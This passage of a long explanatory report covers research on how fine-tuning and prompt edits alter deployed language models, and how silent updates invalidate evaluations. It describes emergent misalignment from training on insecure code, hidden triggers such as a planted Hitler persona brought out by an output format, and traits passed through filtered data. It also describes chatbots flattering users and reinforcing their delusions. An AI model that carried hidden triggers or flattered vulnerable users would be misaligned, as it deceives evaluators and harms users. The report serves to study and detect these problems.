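| Insecure code | GPT-4o | Yes, on all six tests; up 23.1 percentage points on deception |
| Insecure code | 12 open models, two training runs each | In both runs for 2 models, in one run for 3 more |
| Reckless medical advice | 12 open models | In all 12 |

The two models that became misaligned in both runs were among the largest, with more than 200 billion parameters, though another model of that size became misaligned in only one. Many of the test sentences concern safety and harm, which is close to what the medical training had taught, so the medical result is less surprising than it looks. But medical training also made 7 of the 12 models less truthful. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) also found that the effects spread widely. After training on bad advice about medicine, finance or sports, 27% to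 35% of a model's answers to questions outside those subjects were misaligned.

Side effects also depend on when training stops. In one of the insecure-code runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task after 8 of 40 steps and showed no significant misalignment yet, so stopping there would have avoided the side effect. In medical training, misalignment appeared early, and no stopping point avoided it while keeping 90% of the skill.

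Researchers still disagree about what causes emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the competing explanations can't be tested against one another because the models, data and code behind them differ too much. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal signals before fine-tuning partly predict which questions it will answer badly afterwards. The misalignment spreads unevenly, and how it spreads depends on the model's starting weights as well as the new data.

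Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can have a milder side effect, making the model more willing to comply with harmful requests. Schreiber and Goldstein cite research in which it raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51%. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects several proposed reasons: safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply and a small share of the weights, and further training lets the model slip back towards what it learned in pre-training. The choice of examples also matters. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier work that picked harmless examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful ones, and found that training on them weakened safety. The formula above predicts this, since such examples push the weights in a similar direction.

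### Can more training remove the damage?

A little good data may not repair an emergently misaligned model as quickly as early results suggested. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Forty safe examples seemed to repair the model, and the second round of risky advice had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the repaired model could become misaligned again.

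Dubiński and colleagues found that retraining a model to fix a fault can also hide part of it. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The rate of misaligned answers to standard questions fell to about 0.1%. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code training, the rate was 0.41%, compared with zero for the original model.

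Little misalignment remained in that case, but much more remained when the good and bad data were mixed from the start. When a fifth of the training examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions without the coding prompt and to 22.3% with it. A provider could test such a model without a system prompt, find nothing wrong, and later trigger misaligned answers with a harmless prompt edit about output format.

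Restoring the old weights is therefore a much more reliable way to undo training than training again. This requires a stored version from before the fault, which OpenAI had for GPT-4o's flattery but not for GPT-5.5's goblins.

### Prompts that limit or widen what training teaches

Including a system prompt in the training data can also affect how far a new habit spreads. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. The model normally picked up both habits. When the researchers added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

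They call this inoculation prompting, and suggest that it works by making the unwanted habit unsurprising. Training raises a token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave it. If a Spanish word has a probability of 0.05, the increase is proportional to 0.95. If the prompt has already raised the probability to 0.95, the increase is proportional to only 0.05, so training does little to change the weights towards speaking Spanish.

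The method also works against emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", then removed the prompt after training. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, this cut misaligned answers in GPT-4.1 mini from about 20% to 3%. The models still learned to write insecure code. The prompt has to describe the trait. A similarly worded prompt that didn't mention errors in the code gave no protection.

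This may explain why the goblin habit spread beyond the Nerdy prompt, even though that prompt was present whenever OpenAI applied the reward. The prompt included instructions to be playful but didn't mention creatures, so training could still teach the model to bring up goblins without being told to. Explicit instructions to mention goblins might have kept the habit more confined to that prompt, though OpenAI reports no such experiment.

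Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, found that prompts that elicit the bad behaviour more strongly before training tend to protect against it better afterwards. But the method made two of their six models more compliant when users explicitly asked for the unwanted behaviour, as noted in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026).

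An inoculated model can also keep the trait and show it when the prompt changes. Dubiński and colleagues hid 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, among 3,000 harmless examples. After ordinary training, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used that format. After training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", it almost never did so without a system prompt. But restoring the training prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%, and even with the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", the model often identified as Hitler. Results varied widely between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt contained the trait much better.

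In models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, even a prompt as innocent as "You are a direct, honest assistant" could trigger misaligned answers. Two of the lines that xAI blamed for Grok's July posts had an especially strong effect on these models, but they produced no misaligned answers in GPT-4.1 without the harmful training. The effect of a prompt edit therefore depends partly on how earlier training changed the model's weights, which the person making the edit may not know.

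*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that most strongly bring back a trait produce internal signals similar to those under the training prompt. It also found that this similarity predicts the strength of a prompt's effect better than similarity in wording does. A provider could use it to screen prompt edits, but outsiders can't measure it on a closed model.

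Training a model on its own replies reduces the problem. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give obviously false answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. When tested with the same prompt, it gave misaligned answers to 21.6% of the standard questions if another model had written the training replies, but to 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. After training on its own replies, prompts with a harmless or opposite meaning no longer triggered misaligned answers. This matters for commercial models because, according to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in its reinforcement learning, where a model probably learns from replies it has written.

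### Moving a prompt into the weights

Providers can also train a model to behave as if a system prompt were present. This is called context distillation. It saves the cost of processing a long prompt with every request, and it keeps the instructions away from users who might extract them. In the notation used earlier, the aim is to find new weights θ′ such that

p_θ′(y | x) ≈ p_θ(y | s, x).

The model on the right, which sees the prompt s, is the teacher. The one on the left is the student, which has to manage without it. Training reduces a measure of the difference between their probabilities, the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

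KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p(y)),

where q is the student and p the teacher. In the business-plan example from the first section, the old weights gave praise a probability of 0.60 with no system prompt and 0.20 with the edited one. The divergence is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.8), or about 0.38, and it reaches zero when the student also praises the plan 20% of the time.

In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) let the student write its own replies and used the prompted teacher's probabilities to correct each token. They applied this to a system prompt for recognising unsafe statements. Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, classified 30.7% of the test statements correctly without the prompt, 69.5% with it, and 83.1% without it after distillation. The model had also trained on statements from the same datasets, which probably accounts for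 some of its gain over the prompted score.

Distillation can affect a model's performance on other tasks. Ye and colleagues trained the same safety prompt into another small model using both their new method and an older one, in which the student copies replies that the teacher wrote. The older method left the model about 4 points less accurate on medical questions than the new method, which roughly preserved its original accuracy.

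Putting a prompt back after a model has been trained to absorb its contents can lower the model's accuracy. *When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened in 8 of 14 set-ups, often because the prompt overturned answers that the model had got right without it. The set-ups included system prompts for medical and safety questions, hints for simple games and general advice on mathematics. Standard distillation trains only the model's behaviour without the prompt and leaves its behaviour with the prompt unconstrained. When Wang and colleagues added a training term to keep the two alike, the share of correct answers that the prompt overturned fell by an average of 7.2 percentage points.

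A provider that distills a system prompt instruction into a model's weights should test the model both with and without the instruction in the prompt, and perhaps delete it from the prompts its products use. The provider can undo the distillation only by restoring the old weights or training again.

### Prompt edits have side effects too

Within a single product, a bad sentence in the prompt can do as much damage as a bad training run. Anthropic's word limit made its programming agent worse at programming, and by xAI's account, a few lines about tone were enough to make Grok post hate speech. Both edits did more harm than the goblins did.

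Text in a prompt can cause broad misalignment without any training. Schreiber and Goldstein cite experiments in which placing examples of bad medical or security advice in a model's context led to misaligned answers to unrelated questions 2% to 17% of the time. Examples of insecure code did not have this effect in context, although fine-tuning on them can cause it. Text that is useful to one model can also harm another. Ye and colleagues found that advice a larger model had written from its own experience could lower a smaller model's accuracy in mathematics.

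The more dependable difference is that a prompt edit's side effects reach only the requests that carry the edited text, while those of training can reach every product that uses the weights. This difference matters less if nearly everyone uses the model through one app, because an edit to that app's prompt then affects almost everyone too. A company can limit the effects of training by fine-tuning a separate copy of the model for a single product, but it then has to maintain another set of weights.

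Prompt edits are also easier to undo, since restoring the old text is quick and exact as long as the weights and serving software haven't changed. Rolling back the weights is just as exact but slower, and it discards the update's other improvements. Further training is the least certain remedy, as the experiments on repairing misaligned models show. None of these remedies reverses what people did on the model's advice before the provider noticed the problem.

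Removing a prompt edit may not undo all its effects, because the provider may have trained later models on replies the edit influenced. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, used a system prompt to make a model prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the data to leave only numbers and punctuation, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on it. The fine-tuned copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the original model. Placing the same numbers in the model's context had no effect.

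Cloud and colleagues also considered two models that start from the same weights, one of which then takes a small training step. They proved that if the second model takes a small step to imitate the first's output, it generally moves in a compatible direction, whatever the output is about. The hidden transfer largely disappeared between models with different starting points, and it was less consistent in open models than in OpenAI's. It may have played no part in the goblin case, where the training data named the creatures explicitly. But because of it, OpenAI's filter on creature words could remove every mention of goblins from the data and still leave some of the preference behind.

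Deleting a prompt therefore undoes its effects completely only if nobody has trained a model on replies generated with it. To check this, a provider would need to record which system prompt was used for each reply it later trains on.

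## Do evaluation results still hold after an unannounced update?

Outsiders who test chatbots also depend on records, because they publish scores under a product's name and the provider may later change the weights, the prompt or the serving software without changing the name. Whether an old score still applies depends on what changed and what the test measured.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

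Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) first drew wide attention to this problem in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. They queried the models through the API with the default system prompt and a temperature of 0.1, so any large difference probably came from the weights.

| Task | GPT-4, March to June | GPT-3.5, March to June |
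|---|---|---|
| Tell primes from composites (1,000 numbers) | 84.0% to 51.1% correct | 49.6% to 76.2% |
| Count the "happy" numbers in a range (500 ranges) | 83.6% to 35.2% correct | 30.6% to 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions (100) | 21% to 5% answered | 2% to 8% |
| The same questions inside a jailbreak | 78% to 31% answered | 100% to 96% |
| Opinion-poll questions (1,506) | 97.6% to 22.1% answered | Up 2 points |
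| Easy programming problems (50), code run exactly as returned | 52% to 10% passed | 22% to 2% |
| The same code with extra text removed | 52% to 70% passed | 46% to 48% |
| Questions that need several Wikipedia searches | 1.2% to 37.8% correct | Down almost 9 points |
| US medical licensing exam | 86.6% to 82.4% correct | Down 0.8 points |
| Visual puzzles (467) | Up about 2 points, to 27.4% | Up about 2 points, to 12.2% |

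A number is happy if you reach 1 by repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits.

Random variation between runs explains little of the difference between the two versions. GPT-3.5's answers to 27% of the poll questions changed from the March version to the June version. When Chen and colleagues ran each version twice, the answers differed between runs on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version.

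OpenAI offered both versions as dated snapshots, so the updates weren't strictly silent and the versions could be compared. *ChatLog* (2023) instead tracked ChatGPT from month to month. ChatGPT's scores changed in steps, mainly between March and April and between June and July. On one reading-comprehension test, its score fell from 58.07% in March to 48.20% in April. These steps suggest updates but don't show what OpenAI changed.

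### Changed habits or lost ability?

Many readers took the numbers as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the first version of the paper showed a change in behaviour but gave no evidence of lost capability.

In that version, the mathematics test contained 500 numbers, all of them prime, so "yes" was always the right answer. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" in its March version and "composite" in its June version. The March version listed the possible divisors and then stated that none worked, without doing any division. On the programming test, Chen and colleagues had checked only whether the returned text ran as a program. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which make it display neatly in a chat window but stop it from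 running.

The table above comes from the revised paper, which responds to both objections. The critics were right about programming. With the extra text removed, GPT-4's score rose from 52% to 70%.

The revised mathematics test is less conclusive. The March GPT-4 scored 84.0% on its 500 primes and 500 composites, where always answering "prime" would score 50%. But Chen and colleagues drew the composites at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of the composites in that range are even or end in 5. A program that called those numbers composite and all others prime would also score about 84%. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded composites with any factor below 30, which rules out about 95% of those in the range. The March version may have recognised easy composites and guessed on the hard ones, which would be consistent with both results.

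GPT-4 clearly stopped writing out its working between March and June, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. In March, an instruction to think step by step raised accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. In June, the same instruction moved accuracy only from 51.0% to 51.1%, because the model ignored it. In the notation used earlier, A(θ, s) fell for the prompts that Chen and colleagues tried, but two prompts are too few to establish whether the best possible score, A*(θ), fell as well. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded in an October 2023 talk that users needed slightly different prompts to bring out the same capability.

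They also argue, going beyond this evidence, that a model acquires its capabilities in pre-training and that fine-tuning can only bring them out or suppress them. But in the experiments on small transformers described earlier, weight training could add a skill that no prefix could produce, so an update can change ability, although the 2023 comparison doesn't show that the update it examined did.

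Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the distinction is also little help to someone whose software has stopped working. Chen and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to answer one set of questions with "yes" or "no" in square brackets. It complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, because the June version capitalised the word. Formatting can also produce false gains. The March GPT-4 scored 1.2% on the Wikipedia questions partly because the search software couldn't read the layout of its replies, even when they contained the right answer. OpenAI conceded in July 2023 that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse", according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

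### ChatGPT's website compared with its API

Chen and colleagues tested only the API. Kirgis and colleagues compared the API with the website that most people use. They wrote 14 opening messages on subjects such as conspiracies, manic or psychotic experiences, and pseudoscience. Each message started a 20-turn conversation with GPT-4o and another with GPT-5, both on the website and through the API. This produced 56 conversations and 1,120 replies.

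Kimi K2, an open model, played the user. Its instructions described a trusting "seeker" who could follow the chatbot into delusion but shouldn't lead it there. For the website tests, the research assistants used new paid accounts and temporary chats so that one conversation couldn't affect the next.

Two research assistants and a fixed version of GPT-5 graded every reply for eight behaviours. The four negative ones were flattery, escalation, reinforcing a delusion and harmful advice. The four positive ones were pushback, de-escalation, changing the subject to something safer and referring the user to help. Graders rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3 and added the ratings, so a reply with two mild compliments and one extravagant one would score 5 for flattery. The table shows the human graders' average score per reply.

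| | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, website | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All negative behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| All positive behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Reinforcing a delusion | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Referring to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |
| Flattery | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

Someone who tested GPT-4o only through the API would have overstated its negative behaviour on the website by about 70% and seen almost no referrals to help. GPT-5 looked slightly worse on the website than through the API, but with 14 conversations in each group, the GPT-5 differences could be chance. The gap in negative behaviours is 0.31 for GPT-5, with a standard error of about 0.8, and 5.3 for GPT-4o, with a standard error of about 2. Since the two gaps point in opposite directions, evaluators can't correct an API score by adding a fixed amount.

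The gap between the API and website versions of GPT-4o was widest at the start of a conversation. The API version reinforced delusions and escalated from its first replies, while the website version got worse as the conversation went on, and after turn 15 the two were about level. One assistant noted that the website version recommended professional help early on and then, at around turn 7, "started to escalate rapidly". A system prompt whose influence fades would produce this pattern, but so would other differences between the versions. Kirgis and colleagues list post-training, system prompts, tools, the precision of the weights, safety filters and routing as possible causes, but they couldn't separate these causes with their study design.

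The two assistants who did the grading agreed only moderately. Their scores correlated at 0.52 for the positive and negative totals, and much more weakly for harmful advice. The main results still hold with either assistant's scores.

Researchers at Stanford sent users' messages from harmful chatbot conversations to GPT-4o. The new replies contained far fewer behaviours linked to delusion than the originals, most of which had also come from GPT-4o. Much of the drop occurred because the researchers had picked conversations that went badly. They say the original system prompts, memory from earlier chats or a different snapshot may account for the rest, so such replays may understate the problem in real use.

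### One API name in August and October 2025

Kirgis and colleagues also report that GPT-5's behaviour through the API reversed within two months. In August 2025, it showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive, but in October positive behaviour far outweighed negative. GPT-4o's results through the API stayed about the same, so a general change in the test set-up is a less likely explanation.

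Two teams ran these tests. The August figures come from the original run of Spiral-Bench, a public benchmark by Sam Paech, a co-author of the paper. The Princeton-led team produced the October figures. To make the results comparable, the team kept only the 14 opening messages that both runs used, and used GPT-5's grades for both dates.

The October run requested the model under the name gpt-5-chat-latest through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to model providers. According to the paper's appendix, OpenAI documented this name as pointing to the GPT-5 snapshot "currently used in ChatGPT". The name was an alias that OpenAI intended to point to different snapshots over time.

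It is unclear which endpoint produced the August data. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* reported that "GPT-5" had the best score on the benchmark, 87 points, which seems inconsistent with a model that behaved badly ten times as often as it behaved well. The benchmark probably listed more than one GPT-5 endpoint, with the high score belonging to the version for developers. Kirgis and colleagues say they compared results for the same API model, but if the August data came from another endpoint, the reversal would be a difference between two models.

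Assuming the endpoint was the same, OpenAI's 3 October 2025 update to GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, is a good candidate for the cause. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe the new version as trained to detect and respond to signs of distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 27 October, compares it with the version of 15 August. The share of acceptable replies rose from 27.3% to 92.6% on a deliberately hard set of conversations involving delusions, psychosis or mania, and from 50.7% to 97.6% on a similar set about emotional dependence. If the October tests ran after the alias moved to this version, they should have come out much better.

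Kirgis and colleagues conclude that behaviour can change dramatically while the "model, product, interface and version" stay the same. In this case the version probably changed, because OpenAI had retrained the model and published the date of the change. It announced this to ChatGPT users but not to API users. OpenAI's *Changelog* for developers has no entry for gpt-5-chat-latest in October 2025, so a researcher who followed only that page would have seen the behaviour reverse without explanation. OpenAI did record later updates to such aliases there, including those of 10 February and 16 March 2026.

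The update also complicates the comparison between the website and the API. OpenAI began the rollout on 3 October, close to when the API tests were run. Any GPT-5 conversations held on the website before the new version arrived would have used older weights than API conversations held afterward.

### A dated snapshot with opposite results in May and June

Unlike an alias, a dated snapshot is not supposed to change, but *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports that one did. Liu used the GPT-4o snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 as a judge. In each round, a DeepSeek model answered a task twice, once in one of eleven styles, such as citing evidence or reasoning from first principles, and once in a standard step-by-step style. GPT-4o picked the better answer. The program then made the first style more likely to be used again if it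 had won and less likely if it had lost.

Liu wanted to know whether practice on one kind of task would alter the styles the program settled on for another. Let w_B be the list of style weights after practice on tasks of type B alone, and w_AB the list after practice on type A and then type B. The measure is

γ = ‖w_AB − w_B‖ / ‖w_B‖,

where the double bars measure the size of a list, as in the earlier formulas. If γ is zero, the two lists are identical and the earlier practice left no trace.

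In May 2026, eight runs from text tasks to visual ones gave an average γ of 1.18, and none was below 0.74. In June, eight runs of the same protocol all gave a γ of exactly zero. Liu calls a silent model update "the only plausible explanation".

That is an inference, and other results in the same paper weaken it. Liu reached GPT-4o through a reseller, api2d, which could have substituted another model, altered the settings or returned errors. The exact zeros are also suspicious. The program picks styles at random, so even a judge that answered at random should leave slightly different weights each time. Zero in every run would be expected if the judge's verdicts never arrived and the weights never changed. Liu discarded another GPT-4o run as a "data artifact" because its weights were all equal and its accuracy was zero.

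The effect also returned on 27 June, when Liu requested the same snapshot through a second service, DMXAPI, and five runs averaged 1.25. If OpenAI had changed the snapshot after May, either it restored the earlier version within weeks or the two services were supplying different versions. Liu describes a DMXAPI run as a replication on the official API, but also lists the lack of an official replication as a limitation of the study.

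A fault at the first reseller or in the test software therefore explains the June zeros at least as well as an update by OpenAI. Sending the same requests through the reseller and OpenAI's own API on the same day, and keeping the judge's raw verdicts, could have shown which explanation was right. The case still shows that a dated identifier doesn't guarantee a repeatable result when a third party handles the requests.

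### Eighteen months of bandgap predictions

A longer record comes from materials science. A material's bandgap is the energy an electron needs before it can carry current, and it largely determines whether the material is a conductor, semiconductor or insulator. In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) asked four GPT models to predict bandgaps from chemical formulas. They repeated the test with the same prompts and materials at intervals over 18 months, up to December 2025. They measured error as the square root of the average squared difference between the predictions and the reference values, in electronvolts (eV).

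| Model | Average error | Largest departure from that average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.3 eV | 9% |
| A GPT model fine-tuned on the task | 0.84 eV | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.4 eV | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 1.9 eV | 43% |

For GPT-4o, 43% of the average is about 0.8 eV, almost as much as the fine-tuned model's whole error. Venugopal and colleagues attribute the 43% to an endpoint change on 20 November 2024, when performance shifted within a day. They call the update undocumented, but OpenAI's changelog has an entry for that date announcing a new snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-11-20. The entry doesn't mention whether the general name gpt-4o was redirected to it. If the researchers were using the general name and OpenAI redirected it, OpenAI had documented the new version but not the switch. Requesting the older snapshot by its full name should have avoided the jump.

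The smaller figures are harder to interpret because they combine the effects of any updates with ordinary variation between runs. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) similarly criticizes several studies of deployed models, including those by Chen and colleagues and Kirgis and colleagues, for not reporting how small a change they could have detected.

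### Which scores survive

An unannounced update can leave some evaluation results roughly right and others badly out of date. Between March and June 2023, GPT-4's score on the medical exam fell by 4.2 points and its score on visual puzzles rose by about 2, but it answered far fewer poll questions. OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5 Instant was similarly uneven. Compared with the August version, the model's score for conversations about delusion and mania more than tripled, while its accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, went from 46% to 44%.

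Updates that keep a product's name often consist of new post-training aimed at tone, refusals or format, so scores for those are the most likely to become outdated. Scores for knowledge seem to last longer. However, two updates are little evidence for a general rule, and the Claude Code faults described earlier made programming work worse without any change to the weights. The October update also improved scores on subjects its announcement didn't mention. For example, the share of acceptable replies to requests for exploitative sexual content rose from 78.5% to 91.0%. A provider's description of an update therefore doesn't reliably show which results it affects.

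Individual answers can also change while the average stays fairly steady. GPT-4 changed 12.2% of its answers on the medical exam, but its accuracy fell by only 4.2 points. If every changed answer had moved between right and wrong, 8.2% of all answers would have gone from right to wrong and 4.0% from wrong to right. A claim about the exam as a whole would hold up better after such an update than a claim that GPT-4 answers a particular question correctly.

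### Three ways a published result can fail

These cases contain three separate failures, and each calls for different records.

| Failure | Case | What the study should record |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can repeat the result | Liu's GPT-4o judge, May and June 2026 | Full model identifier, both as requested and as returned; date and time of each run; the company that handled the requests; all prompts and settings; number of runs; raw replies |
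| The result describes the API but not the app | GPT-4o in Kirgis and colleagues' tests | Website, app or API; type of account; memory, tools and personality settings; the app's system prompt, if published; any visible switch to another model; a small matched sample from the app |
| The result describes a version no longer in service | GPT-5 Instant before and after 3 October 2025 | First and last test dates; the provider's release notes for that period; whether the name was an alias; the date when someone last checked that the version was still in use |

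Records let a reader see that a result has expired, though they can't restore a version that the provider has withdrawn. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a snapshot of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had found an increase in flagged content. Anyone who tested o4-mini in ChatGPT that week may have described a model that almost nobody used again. By 13 February 2026 OpenAI had removed both GPT-4o and the original GPT-5 from ChatGPT, so Kirgis and colleagues' website results are now historical, although OpenAI did not change the API at that time.

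A model name can also cover two versions at once. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a notice dated 6 August, explains that ChatGPT was getting a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol while Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July version. OpenAI tells the two apart by month. If a paper reports a score for "GPT-5.6 Sol" without naming the product and the date, readers can't tell which version it tested.

The record of an evaluation should include reasoning settings, even if the researcher never changes them. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking in ChatGPT and, by mistake, also shortened the "Extended" option, which it restored on 4 February. A test run on Extended between those dates gave the model less time to reason than the same test would have in December.

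Kaplan's experiments suggest that turning reasoning on or off can affect more than accuracy. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers to questions about self-interest and harmful requests looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice, until more than three-quarters of the data was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew. A safety result from one setting may therefore not hold in the other, and Kaplan recommends testing both.

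The models used to run an evaluation can also change. Kirgis and colleagues used one commercial model as a judge and another model to play the user, and in Liu's study the judge was the unstable component. If an evaluator reruns a test six months later with an updated judge, the score may differ because of the judge alone. Regrading the old replies with the new judge would reveal this, if the evaluator had saved them.

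Pinning a dated snapshot makes a result easier to repeat, but the product people use will keep changing. An alias such as gpt-5-chat-latest follows the product more closely, but its results are harder to repeat. An evaluator who can afford it should run the full test on a snapshot and a smaller part of it on the alias and in the app, then rerun the smaller part whenever the provider announces a change and at regular intervals in between. Venugopal and colleagues suggest using open models with frozen weights for work that must stay comparable for years. Evaluators can also check whether the test itself has changed by running a frozen model on unchanged software alongside the commercial one.

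## How outsiders can detect a change and trace its cause

An evaluator who repeats a test after a suspected update will rarely get exactly the same score, even if the provider has changed nothing. To show that something changed, the evaluator has to know how much an unchanged model's score varies. Finding the cause requires further comparisons, some of which only the provider can make.

### Why two runs of an unchanged model differ

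Most of the variation usually comes from sampling. At any temperature above zero, a model can answer a question correctly one day and get it wrong the next.

Some variation remains at a temperature of zero because servers process many users' requests together in batches. Batch size can change the order in which a chip adds numbers, and because computers round their results, a different order can give a slightly different total. A provider may also send successive requests to different chips. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model writes, and the rest of the reply may then differ too. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" over two weeks. The log probabilities of its possible next tokens kept fluctuating around their averages.

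Checking whether two replies match word for word is therefore a poor way to detect a change. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) turned off random sampling and put 100 questions to two open models, both through commercial services and on their own machines. The services' outputs never exactly matched those from the researchers' machines. In a small study, *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) repeated each prompt 20 or 30 times at a temperature of zero. Distinct answers made up about 24% of GPT-4o mini's replies and 9% of those from a small open model on a local machine. A model that always gave the same answer would score 3% to 5%, or one distinct answer in 30 or 20 replies.

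Graders make errors too. Kaplan, whose experiments on reasoning and harmful training are in the previous section, had a language model label the same 600 replies twice. The labels agreed 98.5% of the time. The grader accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability in his main comparisons, and the tested models' randomness accounted for most of the rest. Asking more questions would therefore have improved his precision more than using a better grader.

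### How large a difference is convincing?

Suppose a model scores 84% on 500 questions in March and 80% on 500 different questions in June. If the questions are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.84 × 0.16/500 + 0.80 × 0.20/500) ≈ 0.024,

or 2.4 percentage points. Dividing the 4-point drop by the standard error gives z ≈ 1.65. An unchanged model would produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, about 10% of the time, so the result is inconclusive. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 8.8 points to a rise of 0.8. With 2,000 questions each time, the standard error halves to 1.2 points and z is about 3.3, a gap that chance would produce only about once in 1,000 comparisons.

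Asking both versions the same questions can achieve this much more cheaply. Of 500 questions, suppose 30 answers (6%) go from right to wrong and 10 (2%) from wrong to right. The score still falls from 84% to 80%, but the standard error is now

√((0.06 + 0.02 − 0.04²)/500) ≈ 0.0125,

which makes z about 3.2. Questions that both versions get right, or both get wrong, no longer add noise to the comparison. The gain depends on how closely the two sets of answers are related. If they were unrelated, about 84 answers would change one way and 64 the other, and z would fall back to 1.65.

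Pairing the old and new versions' answers to each question also reveals losses that an average score can hide. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive releases of open models. When Qwen 3 replaced Qwen 2.5, for example, the answer to a question about the loudest animal on Earth changed from the blue whale, which the test counts as correct, to the howler monkey. On one programming test, each old model had solved 43 to 125 of the problems analyzed, and its replacement failed 10 to 17 of those. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, and running the old version twice would show how many to expect.

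Two common practices make differences look more certain than they are: counting rewordings of the same question as separate questions, and testing repeatedly without adjusting the threshold. Kaplan asked each question in six wordings, and the similarity of the answers as much as tripled the variance of some comparisons. An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 438 false alarms a year.

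### Comparing whole sets of replies

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares replies directly instead of scoring each one as right or wrong, so it also works for tasks without a correct answer. The tester collects replies to the same prompts from two sources. To detect a change over time, the tester queries the same API on two dates. For an open model, the tester can compare a commercial service with the published weights.

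The test counts the positions at which two replies have the same token, and calculates

distance = (average match within set 1) + (average match within set 2) − 2 × (average match between the sets).

In a simple case, each reply is a single token, either "yes" or "no". If version 1 outputs "yes" 80% of the time and version 2 does so 60% of the time, two replies from version 1 match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two from version 2 match with probability 0.52, and one from each with probability 0.56. The distance between the versions is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08, and it would be zero if they were identical. To check whether chance could explain the distance, the tester repeatedly shuffles all the replies into two new sets and counts how often the distance between those sets is at least as large.

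Gao and colleagues tried the test on models after storing their weights at lower precision or adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. With 25 prompts, an average of ten replies to each, and a false-alarm rate set at 5%, the median detection rate was 77.4%. The test also detected fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time after 42 training steps, even though the prompts were passages from Wikipedia. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

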